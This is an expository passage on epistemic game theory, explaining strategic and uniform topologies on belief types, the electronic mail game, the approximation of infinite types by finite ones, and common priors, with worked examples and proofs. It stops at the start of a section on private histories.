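Reporting games grow quickly with the order of beliefs. In the example, the first-order grid has 11 points, so a second-order report is a distribution over 22 combinations of state and report, and there are more than 10²³ such distributions in multiples of 0.01. A game designed for these two types alone could be much smaller, but the uniform result needs one size that works for every pair. As Chen and colleagues noted in 2010, the number of actions grows without bound as k increases, while the guaranteed gap ε shrinks to zero. Differences at high orders may therefore have almost no effect on d. They matter only if they also affect behaviour in games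 with few actions, as they do in the electronic mail game.

### The distance in the electronic mail game

Let G be the investment game, and consider the types of player 1 in the electronic mail game, where each message gets lost with probability α. The smallest losses for Invest are

- h₁(t₁₁ | Invest, G) = 2
- h₁(t₁ₖ | Invest, G) = (1 + α)/(2 − α) for k = 2, 3, 4, …
- h₁(t₁∞ | Invest, G) = 0.

Type t₁₁ knows that the state is bad, so she loses 2 by investing whatever the other player does. For all her later types, the tolerance required for Invest to survive is the smallest loss that player 2's first type, t₂₁, can expect from investing. At any lower tolerance, the elimination of Invest spreads from him to every later type, as before. At this tolerance, he and all the types after him can invest. The required tolerance therefore does not decrease as k grows.

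If α = 0.1, type t₂₁ gives probability 1/1.9, or about 0.526, to the bad state. His best possible expected payoff from investing is 0.474 − 2 × 0.526 = −0.579. The table compares the resulting gaps with the earlier product metric for β = 1/2.

| Type of player 1 | Smallest ε for Invest | Orders of belief shared with t₁∞ | Product distance from t₁∞ is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₁₁ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
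| t₁₂ | 0.579 | 1 | 0.5 |
| t₁₃ | 0.579 | 3 | 0.125 |
| t₁,₁₀ | 0.579 | 17 | 0.000008 |
| t₁∞ | 0 | all | 0 |

The investment game has two actions, so its gap enters d with weight β². If M is at least 2, so that the game's payoffs are within the bound, then

d(t₁ₖ, t₁∞) ≥ β²(1 + α)/(2 − α) for every k ≥ 2.

With α = 0.1 and β = 1/2, the distance never falls below about 0.145. Even with almost perfectly reliable messages, it would stay above 0.125. The types converge in the product topology and satisfy upper convergence but not lower convergence.

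Chen and colleagues also allow negative values of ε in their 2010 version of the distance, so h can measure how much a player prefers an action as well as how much she loses by it. For t₁∞, h is −1 for Invest, which earns 1 more than Not if the other player invests, and −2 for Not, which avoids a loss of 2 if the other player stays out. With β = 1/2, any type less than 1/4 away from t₁∞ has values less than 1 away from these, so both values are negative and both actions are rationalizable for that type. But in the product topology, types for which only Not is rationalizable lie arbitrarily close to t₁∞.

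The two topologies differ in other games too. In *Critical Types*, Ely and Pęski (2011) call a type critical if its rationalizable actions are sensitive to assumptions about arbitrarily high orders of belief. They found that a type is critical exactly when it has common belief in some non-trivial event, and that all types in commonly used type spaces are critical. Most types in T*, in a topological sense, are not critical, but they concede that such types may be inconvenient in applications.

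Common belief in the good state also separates t₁∞ from the other types in the electronic mail game. In *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures*, Bergemann, Morris and Veiel (2024) write that a general link between the 2006 distance and approximate common knowledge remained unclear for years, and they establish such a link for whole information structures.

The same bound applies to the finite types obtained by cutting off the table of probabilities after the row for t₁ₙ and t₂ₙ. However large n is, each of player 1's types in the cut-off table is at least 0.145 from t₁∞ in d. Mertens and Zamir's 1985 theorem shows that finite types are dense in the product topology, but this does not settle whether they are dense under d.

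## Why finite types approximate every type, and what this does not show

Dekel and colleagues proved that finite types are also dense under d, meaning that every type in the universal type space is the limit, in the strategic topology, of a sequence of finite types. In 1985, Mertens and Zamir built their finite models by grouping types with similar beliefs. But in the electronic mail game, such a group can contain both t₁∞, who may invest, and types who never do. The 2006 proof by Dekel and colleagues instead groups types by the actions they can rationalize, without comparing their beliefs directly.

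### Building the finite model

Choose a number of actions m and a permitted error ξ > 0. The construction has four steps.

1. Replace all m-action games with a finite grid of games. Rounding every payoff to the nearest multiple of ξ/3 changes it by at most ξ/6, and so changes the smallest loss h by at most twice that, or ξ/3. Payoffs lie between −M and M, so there are only finitely many rounded games.
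2. Replace all values of ε with a finite grid too, by rounding every h up to a multiple of ξ/3.
3. Give each type a table that lists her rounded h for every action in every game on the grid. Only finitely many tables are possible. Each table that at least one type has becomes a type in the finite model.
4. For each table c, pick any one type t_c that has it as the representative. The new type c then has the belief

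πᵢ[c](c′, θ) = the probability that t_c gives to the state being θ and the other player's type having table c′.

The last step has the same form as in Mertens and Zamir's proof, except that two types in the same group may have quite different beliefs, as long as each action involves nearly the same payoff loss for both types in every game on the grid.

The method adapts a construction that Monderer and Samet used in 1996 to carry approximate equilibria from one information structure to another. An equilibrium fixes what each player expects the others to do, but under ICR a player may hold many different conjectures, so the new model has to preserve every action she can justify with any of them.

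### Why no action becomes much harder to rationalize

Let c be the table of type t. The central claim is that, for every action a and every m-action game g,

hᵢ(c | a, g) ≤ hᵢ(t | a, g) + ξ.

For a game on the grid and a tolerance ε that is a multiple of ξ/3, an action is ε-rationalizable for a type exactly when the action's rounded loss in that type's table is at most ε. Types with the same table therefore have the same ε-rationalizable actions in this game.

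Suppose a is ε-rationalizable for t. Then it is also ε-rationalizable for the representative t_c, who has some conjecture ν that justifies it. To turn ν into a conjecture for the new type c, add up its probabilities within each group: the combination (c′, θ, aⱼ) gets the total probability that ν gives to θ, aⱼ and all types with table c′. The result meets the three conditions in the definition of ICR:

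- Under ν, the other player takes only actions that are ε-rationalizable for his type. Everyone in his group has the same ε-rationalizable actions, so these actions are also ε-rationalizable for the group's representative.
- The new conjecture agrees with c's belief about the state and the other player's new type, because step 4 added up probabilities in the same way.
- The loss from a is the same as before, because payoffs depend only on the actions and the state, and adding up within groups leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

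Let each new type use the actions that are ε-rationalizable for its representative. Each of these actions is within ε of a best reply to a conjecture in which the other player also uses only allowed actions, so elimination never removes any of them. Therefore a is ε-rationalizable for c.

For games on the grid, the only error comes from rounding h up, which adds at most ξ/3. For any other m-action game, moving to the nearest game on the grid and back adds at most another ξ/3 each way, so the total error is at most ξ.

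The argument does not rule out that an action becomes much easier to rationalize in the finite model. An action may fail to be rationalizable for t because of a long chain of eliminations that starts with some distant type. If a representative with different beliefs replaces one of the types in the chain, the chain can break, so that the action survives.

### Why a bound in one direction is enough

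Constructing a sequence requires increasing the number of actions and reducing the error together. In their January 2006 draft, Dekel and colleagues use a single number m for both. The mth finite model is accurate to within 1/m in all m-action games. It also covers games with fewer actions, because duplicating an action doesn't change anyone's smallest loss. So for any fixed game, the error shrinks to zero as m grows, which is lower strategic convergence.

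Lower convergence implies convergence in d, by the results above. It also implies that the finite types' beliefs converge to those of t at every order, because the grids eventually contain close copies of the belief-reporting games.

The proof thus controls beliefs without comparing them directly, but only as the number of games grows. With a fixed set of games, the finite model can badly misrepresent beliefs.

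### The electronic mail game with five types

This example applies the construction to the types in the electronic mail game, with α = 0.1, the investment game as the only game on the grid, and no rounding. The action Not is always rationalizable at no loss, so a type's table depends only on the smallest loss at which Invest is rationalizable.

| Original types | Smallest ε for Invest | New type |
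|---|---|---|
| t₁₁ | 2 | b₁ |
| t₁₂, t₁₃, t₁₄, … | 0.579 | u₁ |
| t₁∞ | 0 | c₁ |
| t₂₁, t₂₂, t₂₃, … | 0.579 | u₂ |
| t₂∞ | 0 | c₂ |

We have reduced infinitely many types to three for player 1 and two for player 2. Four of the new types have the same beliefs whichever representatives we choose. Type b₁ is certain that the state is bad and that the other player is u₂, while c₁ and c₂ are certain that the state is good and that they face each other. Type u₁ is certain that the state is good and that the other player is u₂, because every original type in her group is certain that the state is good and that the other player is one of t₂₁, t₂₂, ….

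The choice of representative matters for u₂. Suppose first that t₂₁ represents the group. Type u₂ then assigns probability 0.526 to facing b₁ in the bad state and 0.474 to facing u₁ in the good state. Like t₂₁, he expects at best −0.579 from investing. At any tolerance below 0.579 he stays out, and so does u₁, who is certain that she faces him. At 0.579 both can invest. With this choice, the five types reproduce every smallest ε in the original game.

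Suppose instead that t₂₂ represents the group. He knows that the state is good and that player 1 is t₁₂ or t₁₃, so u₂ is certain that the state is good and that the other player is u₁. Since u₁ is likewise certain of the good state and of facing u₂, the good state is common knowledge between them, and Invest becomes rationalizable for both at ε = 0. The one-sided bound still holds, because 0 is less than 0.579, but the model now allows an action by which every original type in these two groups would lose at least 0.579.

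Averaging the beliefs in a group does not solve the problem. Under the common prior, the types in u₂ on average assign probability 0.1 to the bad state and 0.9 to the good state with player 1's type in u₁. With these beliefs, investing earns u₂ up to 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7. Gossner and Veiel (2026), in *Direct Representations for Interim Correlated Rationalizability*, find the same effect in a similar game. Merging all types for whom the same actions survive removes the information that supported the eliminations, and an eliminated action becomes rationalizable again.

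Adding more games corrects the model one type at a time. A game in which players report their first-order beliefs puts t₂₁ in its own group, because t₂₁ gives the good state probability 0.474 and all later types of player 2 give it probability 1. Player 1's types t₁₂, t₁₃ and so on still share a group, and if t₁₃ represents that group, the smallest loss for Invest is again 0 for every type in it. A game with second-order reports separates t₁₂ from player 1's later types, one with third-order reports separates t₂₂ from player 2's later types, and so on. Once a type and all the types before it in the list have their own groups, the model preserves the chain of eliminations that reaches that type and gives its smallest loss correctly, however the later types are grouped.

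But a finite set of games produces only finitely many tables, so infinitely many email types still share one. If the representatives come from far enough along the list, the finite model gives these types common knowledge of the good state and is wrong by 0.579 for all of them. This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns one type at a time. Any given t₁ₖ eventually leaves the shared groups as games are added, but the number of games needed grows with k.

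Chen and colleagues describe finite models that work the same way. In their version of the email game, the players follow the original beliefs until they have received n messages, and then wrongly conclude that the good state is common knowledge. For each fixed number of messages, the type in the finite model converges strategically to the original type as n grows, although the last types in every finite model are wrong.

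### How complex the approximating types are

With two states, two actions, payoffs between −2 and 2 and a permitted error of 0.1, each payoff in the proof's grid of games has 121 possible values. A game has 16 payoffs, two for each of the eight combinations of actions and state, so the grid contains about 2 × 10³³ games, and a table has two entries for each game. Many games are redundant and most conceivable tables belong to no type, so a particular type may have a far simpler approximation, as the email types do, but the proof does not provide it. The proof also takes the smallest losses of the original types as input, so an analyst who doesn't know how those types behave cannot use it to find out.

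Dekel and colleagues describe the approximating types as "quite complex" and see their theorem as only limited support for the simple type spaces used in applied work. Finite types could in principle capture the richness of the universal type space, but the theorem does not show that any particular small model is a harmless simplification. A researcher who assumes two types per player still has to argue that two are enough for her question.

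They also warn against a common way of generalising from finite models, which is to fix the number of types and show that a result holds for almost all beliefs those types could have. In almost all such models, no two types of a player have the same first-order belief, so a first-order belief determines the whole hierarchy. This is a strong restriction. In addition, small changes to the numbers in a model of fixed size do not correspond to small distances in the strategic topology. A result that holds for almost all these models therefore need not be close to what holds in an arbitrary type space.

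### A dense set that is also small

A dense set can still be small, as the set of fractions is within the real numbers. Dekel and colleagues apply two standard tests of whether a set is "generic", meaning roughly that its members are typical of the space. The set of finite types fails both tests, in the product topology and in the strategic topology, whenever there are at least two payoff states.

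The first test requires the set to be open as well as dense. The set of finite types is not open, because every finite type has infinite types arbitrarily close to it. Infinite types are therefore also dense. We can construct these nearby infinite types from any finite type space by letting each player privately observe an extra whole number. Small numbers are more likely than large ones, and each number changes the player's beliefs very slightly, by a different amount. Each player then considers infinitely many belief hierarchies possible for the other player, so her type is infinite. As the information in the extra numbers shrinks to zero, these infinite types converge strategically to the finite type they came from.

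The second test is whether the set of finite types is of first category, meaning that it is a union of countably many closed sets, none of which contains a nonempty open set. For each n, let F_n be the set of types that belong to a model with at most n types per player. F_n is closed, because a limit of beliefs that each give positive probability to at most n types cannot give positive probability to more than n. It contains no nonempty open set, because infinite types lie arbitrarily close to each of its members. The set of finite types is the union of the sets F_n, so it is of first category.

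Dekel and colleagues add that it is not obvious why this smallness should matter strategically. A researcher who wants to approximate behaviour needs a finite type nearby, and density guarantees that one exists. Smallness would matter to someone arguing that the players' true type is probably finite.

Which types count as typical also depends on the topology. Ely and Pęski call a type critical if its behaviour is sensitive to beliefs at arbitrarily high orders. Critical types are exceptional in the product topology, but Chen and colleagues proved that they form an open and dense set in the strategic topology. If an analyst knows a player's beliefs only up to some finite order, there is always a non-critical type with those beliefs, whose behaviour would not be sensitive to further errors. But she cannot rule out that the true type is critical, and if it is, then for a strict enough standard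 of accuracy her predictions will fail in some game.

### A trade that no common prior allows

The construction takes its beliefs from separately chosen representatives, so the finite model may lack a common prior even if the original has one. In the email game, for example, with t₂₂ as representative, b₁ is certain that she faces u₂, while u₂ is certain that he does not face b₁. No prior that gives b₁ positive probability can produce both beliefs.

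Dekel and colleagues use a simple trade game to show that the approximating finite types cannot always be given a common prior. The payoff state is L or R, and each player says Yes or No to a trade. Saying No always gives zero, and the table shows what a player gets by saying Yes.

| | θ = L, other says Yes | θ = R, other says Yes | Other says No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 says Yes | 1 | −2 | −2 |
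| Player 2 says Yes | −2 | 1 | −2 |

State L favours player 1 and state R favours player 2, but the players always lose 1 in total if they trade. If a player assigns probability p to both the state favouring her and the other player saying Yes, she expects 3p − 2 from saying Yes, as in the investment game.

Suppose each player has a single type, player 1 gives L probability 2/3, and player 2 gives R probability 2/3. Both know that they disagree. If each expects the other to say Yes, saying Yes has an expected payoff of exactly zero for each, so Yes is rationalizable for both at ε = 0.

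Suppose the players have a finite type space with a common prior that gives every type positive probability, and allow a tolerance of 1/4. A type can say Yes only if 3p − 2 is at least −1/4, so p must be at least 7/12. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of types for whom Yes is 1/4-rationalizable, and let q be the prior probability that both players' types are in these sets. Every type in S₁ gives probability at least 7/12 to the state being L and the other player's type being in S₂. Averaging over S₁, which has probability at least q, the prior probability that the state is L and both types are in their sets is at least 7q/12. By the same argument for player 2, the probability that the state is R and both types are in their sets is also at least 7q/12. These two probabilities add up to q, so q ≥ 14q/12, which is possible only if q is zero. S₁ and S₂ are therefore empty, and no type can say Yes.

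The same reasoning works for any tolerance below 1/2, since the required p then exceeds 1/2. So the smallest loss for Yes is at least 1/2 for every finite type with a common prior, while it is zero for the players who disagree. The trade game has two actions, so if M is at least 2, the distance d between every such finite type and the types of the players who disagree is at least β²/2, or 0.125 if β is 1/2. Finite types with a common prior are therefore not dense in the strategic topology.

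The penalty for a lone Yes is essential. In the earlier betting game, a player who bet alone lost only the fee. She could conjecture that the other player would bet only in the state that favoured her, so betting was ICR even with a common prior. That conjecture does not help here, because she still loses 2 if the other player says No in the unfavourable state.

### Why common priors looked harmless in the product topology

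Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, had shown that finite types with a common prior are dense in the product topology. His leading example uses the same two beliefs. Player 1 owns an asset that is worth 1 in state L and 2 in state R. She gives L probability 2/3, so she values the asset at 4/3. Player 2 gives R probability 2/3 and so values it at 5/3. Both expect to gain from a sale at 3/2, and this is common knowledge.

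To reproduce these beliefs with a common prior, Lipman makes many equally likely copies of each state. Player 1's information puts two copies of L with one copy of R, so she gives L probability 2/3 in each group. Player 2's information puts one copy of L with two copies of R. Player 1 uses up the copies of L faster, so the remaining copies of R form a last group in which she knows that the state is R. Player 2 has a last group in which he knows that it is L. These last groups offset the disagreement everywhere else, and adding more copies moves them further from the first groups.

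With four copies of each state, each player has three types. Oyama (2015), in *Properties of the Product Topology on the Universal Type Space*, writes out the common prior, which has six positive entries.

| θ | Player 1's type | Player 2's type | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
| L | 1 | 2 | 1/8 |
| L | 2 | 3 | 2/8 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 1/8 |
| R | 3 | 2 | 2/8 |

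Player 1's type 1 assigns probability 2/3 to L. She knows that player 2 is type 1 or 2, both of which assign probability 2/3 to R. Her first two orders of belief therefore match those of the original player 1. Her third-order belief differs because player 2's type 2 thinks player 1 is probably type 3, who knows that the state is R.

In the trade game, this difference at the third order is enough to change what players do. Suppose the tolerance is below 1. Type 3 of each player knows that the state is unfavourable and says No. Type 2 of each player could gain only against the other player's type 3, so type 2 also says No. Player 1's type 1 can then gain only if the state is L and the other player also has type 1, which has probability 1/3. She expects 3 × 1/3 − 2 = −1 and says No, and player 2's type 1 does the same. These types would lose at least 1 by saying Yes, while the players whose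 beliefs they match at two orders would lose nothing. Models with more copies match more orders, but by the argument above the loss never falls below 1/2.

Lipman's general theorem covers any finite model in which the players agree on which states are possible, even if they disagree about the probabilities. For every state in such a model and every N, some finite model with a common prior contains a state at which all beliefs up to order N are the same as in the original state. If the players disagree about what is possible, an arbitrarily small change in their probabilities removes that disagreement, so the result extends to the whole universal type space. *Finite order implications of common priors in infinite models* (Lipman 2010) considers models with countably many states, where the players' probabilities for remote states must also not shrink at different rates.

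A common prior therefore restricts the infinite hierarchy but hardly restricts any finite part of it. Lipman noted that behaviour is not continuous in the product topology, and he warned against concluding that models without a common prior are uninteresting.

The players who disagree in the trade game have a neighbourhood in the strategic topology that contains no finite type with a common prior. In 2017, Chen and colleagues proved that such neighbourhoods exist arbitrarily close to every type, in contrast to the earlier density result. An analyst who knows a player's type only approximately can therefore never rule out that the true type behaves in a way no common-prior type approximates in all games. A common prior may still work well in a particular game, but she has to check each case.

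Their theorem counts a type as having a common prior only if the prior gives that type positive probability, so it does not cover models in which types vary continuously and each has probability zero. For these models, they compared whole type spaces, treating two as close if every type in either is close to some type in the other. The set of type spaces without a common prior again contains an open and dense set, and for whole type spaces this holds even if one measures the closeness of types in the product topology.

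These negative results concern players whose beliefs fit no common prior. Bergemann and colleagues, and Gossner and Veiel, prove that finite models are dense among common-prior models under other notions of closeness. A modeller who assumes a common prior from the start can therefore replace an infinite model with a finite common-prior model that is close to it in those senses.

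## Closeness across all games at once, and closeness described by beliefs, 2006–2017

The density theorem lets a modeller choose her finite type after she knows the game. If she later studies a game with more actions, she may need a larger model. This is awkward in mechanism design, where a designer compares many sets of rules for the same players and wants one finite type that behaves almost like the original under all of them.

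### One finite type for every game

Dekel and colleagues defined a stricter distance for this purpose:

d_US(t, t′) = sup |hᵢ(t | a, G) − hᵢ(t′ | a, G)|,

where the supremum covers every action a in every finite game G with payoffs between −M and M. The uniform strategic topology is the topology that d_US generates. Unlike d, it gives large games full weight: if two types are 0.001 apart under d_US, no action's smallest loss differs by more than 0.001 in any game of any size.

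Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris stated in their 2006 article that finite types are not dense in this topology, so some types cannot be approximated well by a finite type in all games simultaneously. Their argument relied on Proposition 2, according to which d_US is equivalent to a distance between beliefs. That distance is roughly the largest difference between the probabilities that two types assign to any event about the state and finitely many orders of the other player's beliefs. Given this equivalence, they could use an argument from an unpublished 2002 paper by Stephen Morris to show that finite types are not dense.

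Chen and Xiong showed in 2008 that Proposition 2 is false. In their counterexample, type t has common certainty that θ = 0, while type tⁿ has common certainty that both players give θ = 0 probability 1 − 1/n. Type t gives probability 1 to the event that the other player is completely certain that θ = 0, and every tⁿ gives it probability 0, so the distance between their beliefs never shrinks. But their behaviour does converge. In the investment game, where θ = 0 is the bad state, playing Invest requires type t to accept a loss of 2 and type tⁿ a loss of 2 − 3/n, a gap of only 0.03 when n is 100. The gap shrinks at this rate in every other game too, because if a completely certain player can justify an action, an almost certain player can justify it by accepting only a slightly larger loss.

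The other half of Proposition 2, that closeness in the belief distance implies closeness in d_US, is true, but its proof had a gap. The conjecture assigned to the second type might include actions of the other player that had not survived elimination. Chen and Xiong repaired the proof by replacing any eliminated actions with surviving ones. The theorem that finite types are dense under d does not use Proposition 2, so it still held. But whether they are dense under d_US was now an open question, and work on a different problem answered it.

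### Measuring beliefs at every order

Dekel and colleagues acknowledged that they had no description of their topology in terms of beliefs. By their definition, anyone who wants to know whether two types are close has to compare what they can rationalize in every finite game. In 2007, Alfredo Di Tillio and Eduardo Faingold proposed a distance that uses beliefs alone. They then joined Chen and Xiong to write the 2010 article *Uniform topologies on types*, in which Chen and colleagues define

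d_UW(t, t′) = sup dₖ(t, t′), over all orders k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here dₖ is the Prokhorov distance between the kth-order beliefs, using dₖ₋₁ to measure distance between the other player's beliefs of order k − 1. The metric for the product topology multiplies dₖ by βᵏ, so high orders barely affect the distance. The metric d_UW, which generates the uniform-weak topology, gives every order the same weight.

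Under this distance, a type is within 1 − p of common certainty that the state is good exactly when it has common p-belief that the state is good. In the example with two private signals, a high type gives probability 0.81 to the state being good and the other player also being high, so the good state is common 0.81-belief and her distance from common certainty is 0.19. If the signals are right 99 per cent of the time, the distance falls to about 0.02. In the electronic mail game with α = 0.1, the good state is common p-belief only for p up to 0.474, so the distance of t₁ₖ from t₁∞ is 0.526 for every k from 2 onwards.

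Chen and colleagues proved that

d_US(t, t′) ≤ 4M · d_UW(t, t′),

so types whose beliefs are uniformly close behave similarly in all games. With signals that are 99 per cent accurate and payoffs between −2 and 2, for instance, replacing a high type with one who has common certainty of the good state changes no action's smallest loss by more than 0.16.

The proof goes through the elimination one round at a time. Suppose the beliefs of t and t′ differ by less than δ at every order, and some conjecture justifies action a for t with a loss of at most γ. Type t′ gives almost the same probabilities, up to δ, to types of the other player within δ of those that t considers. By the previous round, these neighbouring types can take the same actions if the tolerance rises to γ + 4Mδ. So t′ can hold nearly the same conjecture, except for a probability of at most δ. The difference between two payoffs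 lies between −2M and 2M, so this exception costs her at most 4Mδ. The extra tolerance doesn't accumulate, because ε-rationalizability allows the same loss in every round. (A conjecture can jump between neighbouring types, so the full proof finds a separate conjecture against each alternative to a and uses a minimax theorem to show that this is enough.)

The choice of the Prokhorov distance matters. Suppose a player assigns probability 0.01 to the state being bad and the other player having common certainty of this, and probability 0.99 to the state being good and the other player having the same type as hers. Her uniform-weak distance from common certainty of the good state is 0.01. If the other player invests when he has this type, she expects 3 × 0.99 − 2 = 0.97 from investing, so she can invest too. But her expectation of his expectation of her expectation, and so on, of the probability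 of the good state equals 0.99ᵏ after k steps, which is about 0.37 at the hundredth step and below 0.01 at the five hundredth. The bounded Lipschitz metric, another standard way to measure weak convergence, is sensitive to these repeated expectations. At any fixed order, the same beliefs converge under this metric as under the Prokhorov distance, but its uniform version puts this player far from common certainty. This remains true if a smaller positive probability replaces 0.01, because the repeated expectations still fall to zero.

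### Why finite types fail when all games count

Chen and Xiong (2008), in *Topologies on Types: Connections*, constructed an infinite type that no sequence of finite types approaches under d_US. The 2010 article uses a more familiar example, the electronic mail game with half of all messages lost and no separate case of common knowledge. Every type in the game's list after the first assigns probability 2/3 to the other player having the previous type and 1/3 to his having the next. Chen and colleagues first show that any two types of the same player in this list are at least 2/3 apart in d_UW.

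Suppose a type in a finite model is less than 1/3 away from one of these email types. The email type gives probability at least 1/3 to the next type in the list, so the finite type must give positive probability to some type in its model that is less than 1/3 away from that next type. Repeating this argument down the list shows that the model must contain a type this close to every later email type. No type can be this close to two email types of the same player, since those are at least 2/3 apart. The finite model would therefore need infinitely many types, which is a contradiction.

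To turn this difference in beliefs into a difference in behaviour, Chen and colleagues designed a family of games in which players name types from the list. Instead of naming t₂₁, player 2 can choose one of two bets. Compared with naming t₂₁, the first bet gains 1 if the state is bad and player 1 names t₁₁, and loses 2 if the state is good and player 1 names t₁₂. The second bet loses 1 in the first case and gains 2 in the second. Type t₂₁ gives the two cases probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, so it expects to gain nothing from either bet. A player who gave each case probability 1/2 would expect to gain 1/2 from the second bet. Naming t₂₁ is therefore nearly optimal only for a player whose beliefs are close to those of t₂₁, and the same holds for the other types in the list.

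Every finite type is therefore at least M/6 away from each of these email types under d_US. With payoffs between −2 and 2, any finite type differs from a given email type by more than 0.33 in the smallest loss for some action in some game. By the density theorem, a larger model can fix the error in that game, but a game with more actions will then produce an error above 0.33 again.

Finite types are nowhere dense in the uniform strategic topology, meaning that every neighbourhood of any type contains a smaller neighbourhood with no finite types. Suppose the belief of any finite type of player 2 is mixed with that of t₂₁, with a weight of 1/(n + 1) on t₂₁. The mixture differs from the finite type by at most 1/(n + 1) at every order, so the two behave almost identically in all games when n is large. But a game can include a side bet on player 1 naming t₁₁, with stakes that make the bet exactly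 fair for the mixture. A finite type is sure to lose this bet, because no type in a finite model can name t₁₁ when the tolerance is small enough. Finite types therefore cannot approach the mixture, however small the weight on t₂₁.

A mechanism designer therefore cannot assume that a single finite type space will work for every mechanism she might consider. She can still use the density theorem if she limits the number of actions in advance.

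### When the limit is itself finite

Uniform-weak convergence implies convergence in the strategic topology. Chen and colleagues proved the converse when the limit is a finite type, using a single game for each finite type space and degree of closeness. Each player names a belief from a finite grid that includes the beliefs of all her types in the model. If the other player also names one of his types in the model, a scoring rule rewards her for accuracy, as in the belief-reporting game of 2006. If he names anything else, she gets a low payoff for naming a type in the model. Naming one's own type is then a best reply when everyone does it, but a type whose beliefs at order k differ noticeably from those of a type t in the model can no longer name t after k rounds of elimination. The game of 2006 needs more actions for each further order of beliefs. In the new game, a player who names a type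 reports an entire hierarchy with one action, so a fixed number of actions is enough to detect differences at any order.

This equivalence helps a researcher who starts from a finite model and worries that the players' true beliefs are slightly different. Her predictions are safe in every game if the true beliefs are uniformly close to those in the model. Otherwise, the difference will affect her predictions in some game. In the density theorem, the finite types are the approximations and the limit may be infinite, so the equivalence need not hold.

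Each infinite sequence of zeros and ones defines a type who is certain that the state equals the first digit and that the other player's type is the one defined by the remaining digits. Any two different sequences give types whose uniform-weak distance is 1. There are uncountably many such types, so no countable set of types can be dense in the uniform-weak topology. But the proof of the 2006 density theorem uses only countably many finite types. Some infinite types must therefore be strategic limits of finite types whose beliefs never become uniformly close to the infinite types' beliefs.

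The 2010 article left open whether uniform-weak convergence is necessary for uniform strategic convergence when the limit is an infinite type. In 2017, Chen and colleagues proved that it is. The uniform strategic topology, the stricter of the two 2006 topologies, is therefore the same as the uniform-weak topology and can be described entirely in terms of beliefs.

### Critical types

Ely and Pęski call a type critical if convergence to it in the product topology does not guarantee that behaviour converges in every game, and regular otherwise. As Chen and colleagues restate the condition, a type is critical when, for some p > 0, it has common p-belief in a closed set that is not the whole universal type space. A closed set here is one that contains all its limits in the product topology.

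Every finite type meets this condition with p = 1. In the example with two private signals, both players are certain that each of them has hierarchy h or l, certain that both are certain of this, and so on. The set {h, l} is closed because it is finite, and it omits almost all of T*. In any other finite model, a finite set of hierarchies is also common certainty. A type outside the model can share this certainty for a thousand orders and then depart from it, and for some such departures the difference matters in some game. Many infinite models also meet the condition. For example, the types in the electronic mail game are critical, as are almost all types in any type space with a common prior.

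A regular type has no such common belief for any positive p. Whatever closed restriction a modeller proposes, the probability assigned at some level of beliefs about beliefs falls below p. She therefore cannot build a regular type from the usual assumptions, such as that both players know the possible signals or the prior.

Critical types are exceptional in the product topology in the sense that they form a set of first category, which does not measure how often they occur among real players or in economic models. If behaviour must converge equally fast in all games, no type is regular. Chen and colleagues point out that every type is then the product limit of some sequence whose behaviour does not converge uniformly.

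### Frames

The description of the uniform strategic topology is too strict for the ordinary strategic topology because it compares the probabilities of all events, many of which do not matter in a fixed game. For example, a player deciding whether to invest needs to know how likely it is that the state is good and the other player invests, but his exact beliefs are irrelevant once she knows what he will do. Chen and colleagues therefore compare beliefs about only a limited set of events at a time.

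They call such a set a frame. A frame divides each player's types in T* into finitely many cells in such a way that a player's beliefs about the state and the other player's cell determine her own cell. Some examples for the investment game show what this requires:

- Divide each player's types according to whether they give the good state probability at least 2/3. This is a frame, because beliefs about the state alone determine a player's cell.
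- Divide player 1's types according to whether they give probability at least 0.8 to player 2 being in the optimistic group above, but put all of player 2's types in one cell. This is not a frame, because player 1's beliefs about the state and that single cell do not determine her own cell. Dividing player 2's types at 2/3 makes it one.
- Divide each player's types according to whether they can rationalize Invest. This is a frame, because Invest is rationalizable exactly when a player gives probability at least 2/3 to the state being good and the other player being in the cell that can invest.

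The last example extends to every game if one puts types with the same rationalizable actions in the same cell. Chen and colleagues call the resulting partition the game's strategic frame.

For each frame, they define a distance like d_UW that uses only the events in the frame. They prove that a sequence of types converges in the strategic topology if and only if this distance goes to zero on every frame. The beliefs must still converge equally fast at all orders, but the speed may now differ between frames.

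The theorem explains how finite models can approximate the electronic mail types game by game but not in all games at once. In the finite models described earlier, players follow the original beliefs until they have received n messages and then conclude that the good state is common knowledge. If half of all messages get lost, the types in these models stay at least 1/3 away from the original types in d_UW. But a frame has only finitely many cells, so once n is large, the cell that contains a player's nth email type also contains infinitely many of her other email types. Among these are types that agree with common knowledge up to any given order. At every order, the last type in the finite model is therefore arbitrarily close to some type in that cell, and its distance on the frame is zero. The earlier types have the original beliefs about their neighbours in the list, so their distance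 on the frame is also zero.

Checking every frame is difficult, but a researcher who studies one game can check only that game's strategic frame. If the types converge on it, every action that is rationalizable for the limit type is also rationalizable along the sequence, provided players tolerate a loss that shrinks to zero. Behaviour in a single game can also converge when the types do not converge on its frame. For example, if payoffs depend only on a player's own action and the state, behaviour converges whenever first-order beliefs do, even if higher-order beliefs do not. Failure on some frame therefore proves only that the approximation fails in some game, which may not be the one she is studying.

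She also needs to find the strategic frame, which requires knowing which actions each type can rationalize. The general definition of a frame avoids this circularity because it is stated only in terms of beliefs, but it allows divisions of types that no game produces, such as a division by whether the probability a type gives to the good state is a rational number.

Common p-belief would be an easier test. Monderer and Samet, and Kajii and Morris, had used it in the 1990s to describe when common-prior models have similar equilibria. Chen and colleagues tried the natural counterpart for single types, which requires that if an event is common p-belief for the limit type, then a slightly larger event is common belief, at a slightly lower p, for types far enough along the sequence. Convergence in the strategic topology implies this condition, and the two are equivalent when the limit is a finite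 type. They found a counterexample with an infinite limit type, in which all common beliefs converge but behaviour does not.

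## Private histories as ready-made finite type spaces, from 2002

The approximation theorems help an analyst who has a belief hierarchy and wants a simpler one that leads to similar behaviour. In a one-shot game, the analyst often doesn't know which hierarchies the players have, because they formed their beliefs before the game. But if the players in a dynamic game start with no private information and then act repeatedly, each seeing only her own signals, all their private information comes from play. An analyst who knows how the signals arise and which strategies the players use can then write down their type space exactly.

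### How play generates types

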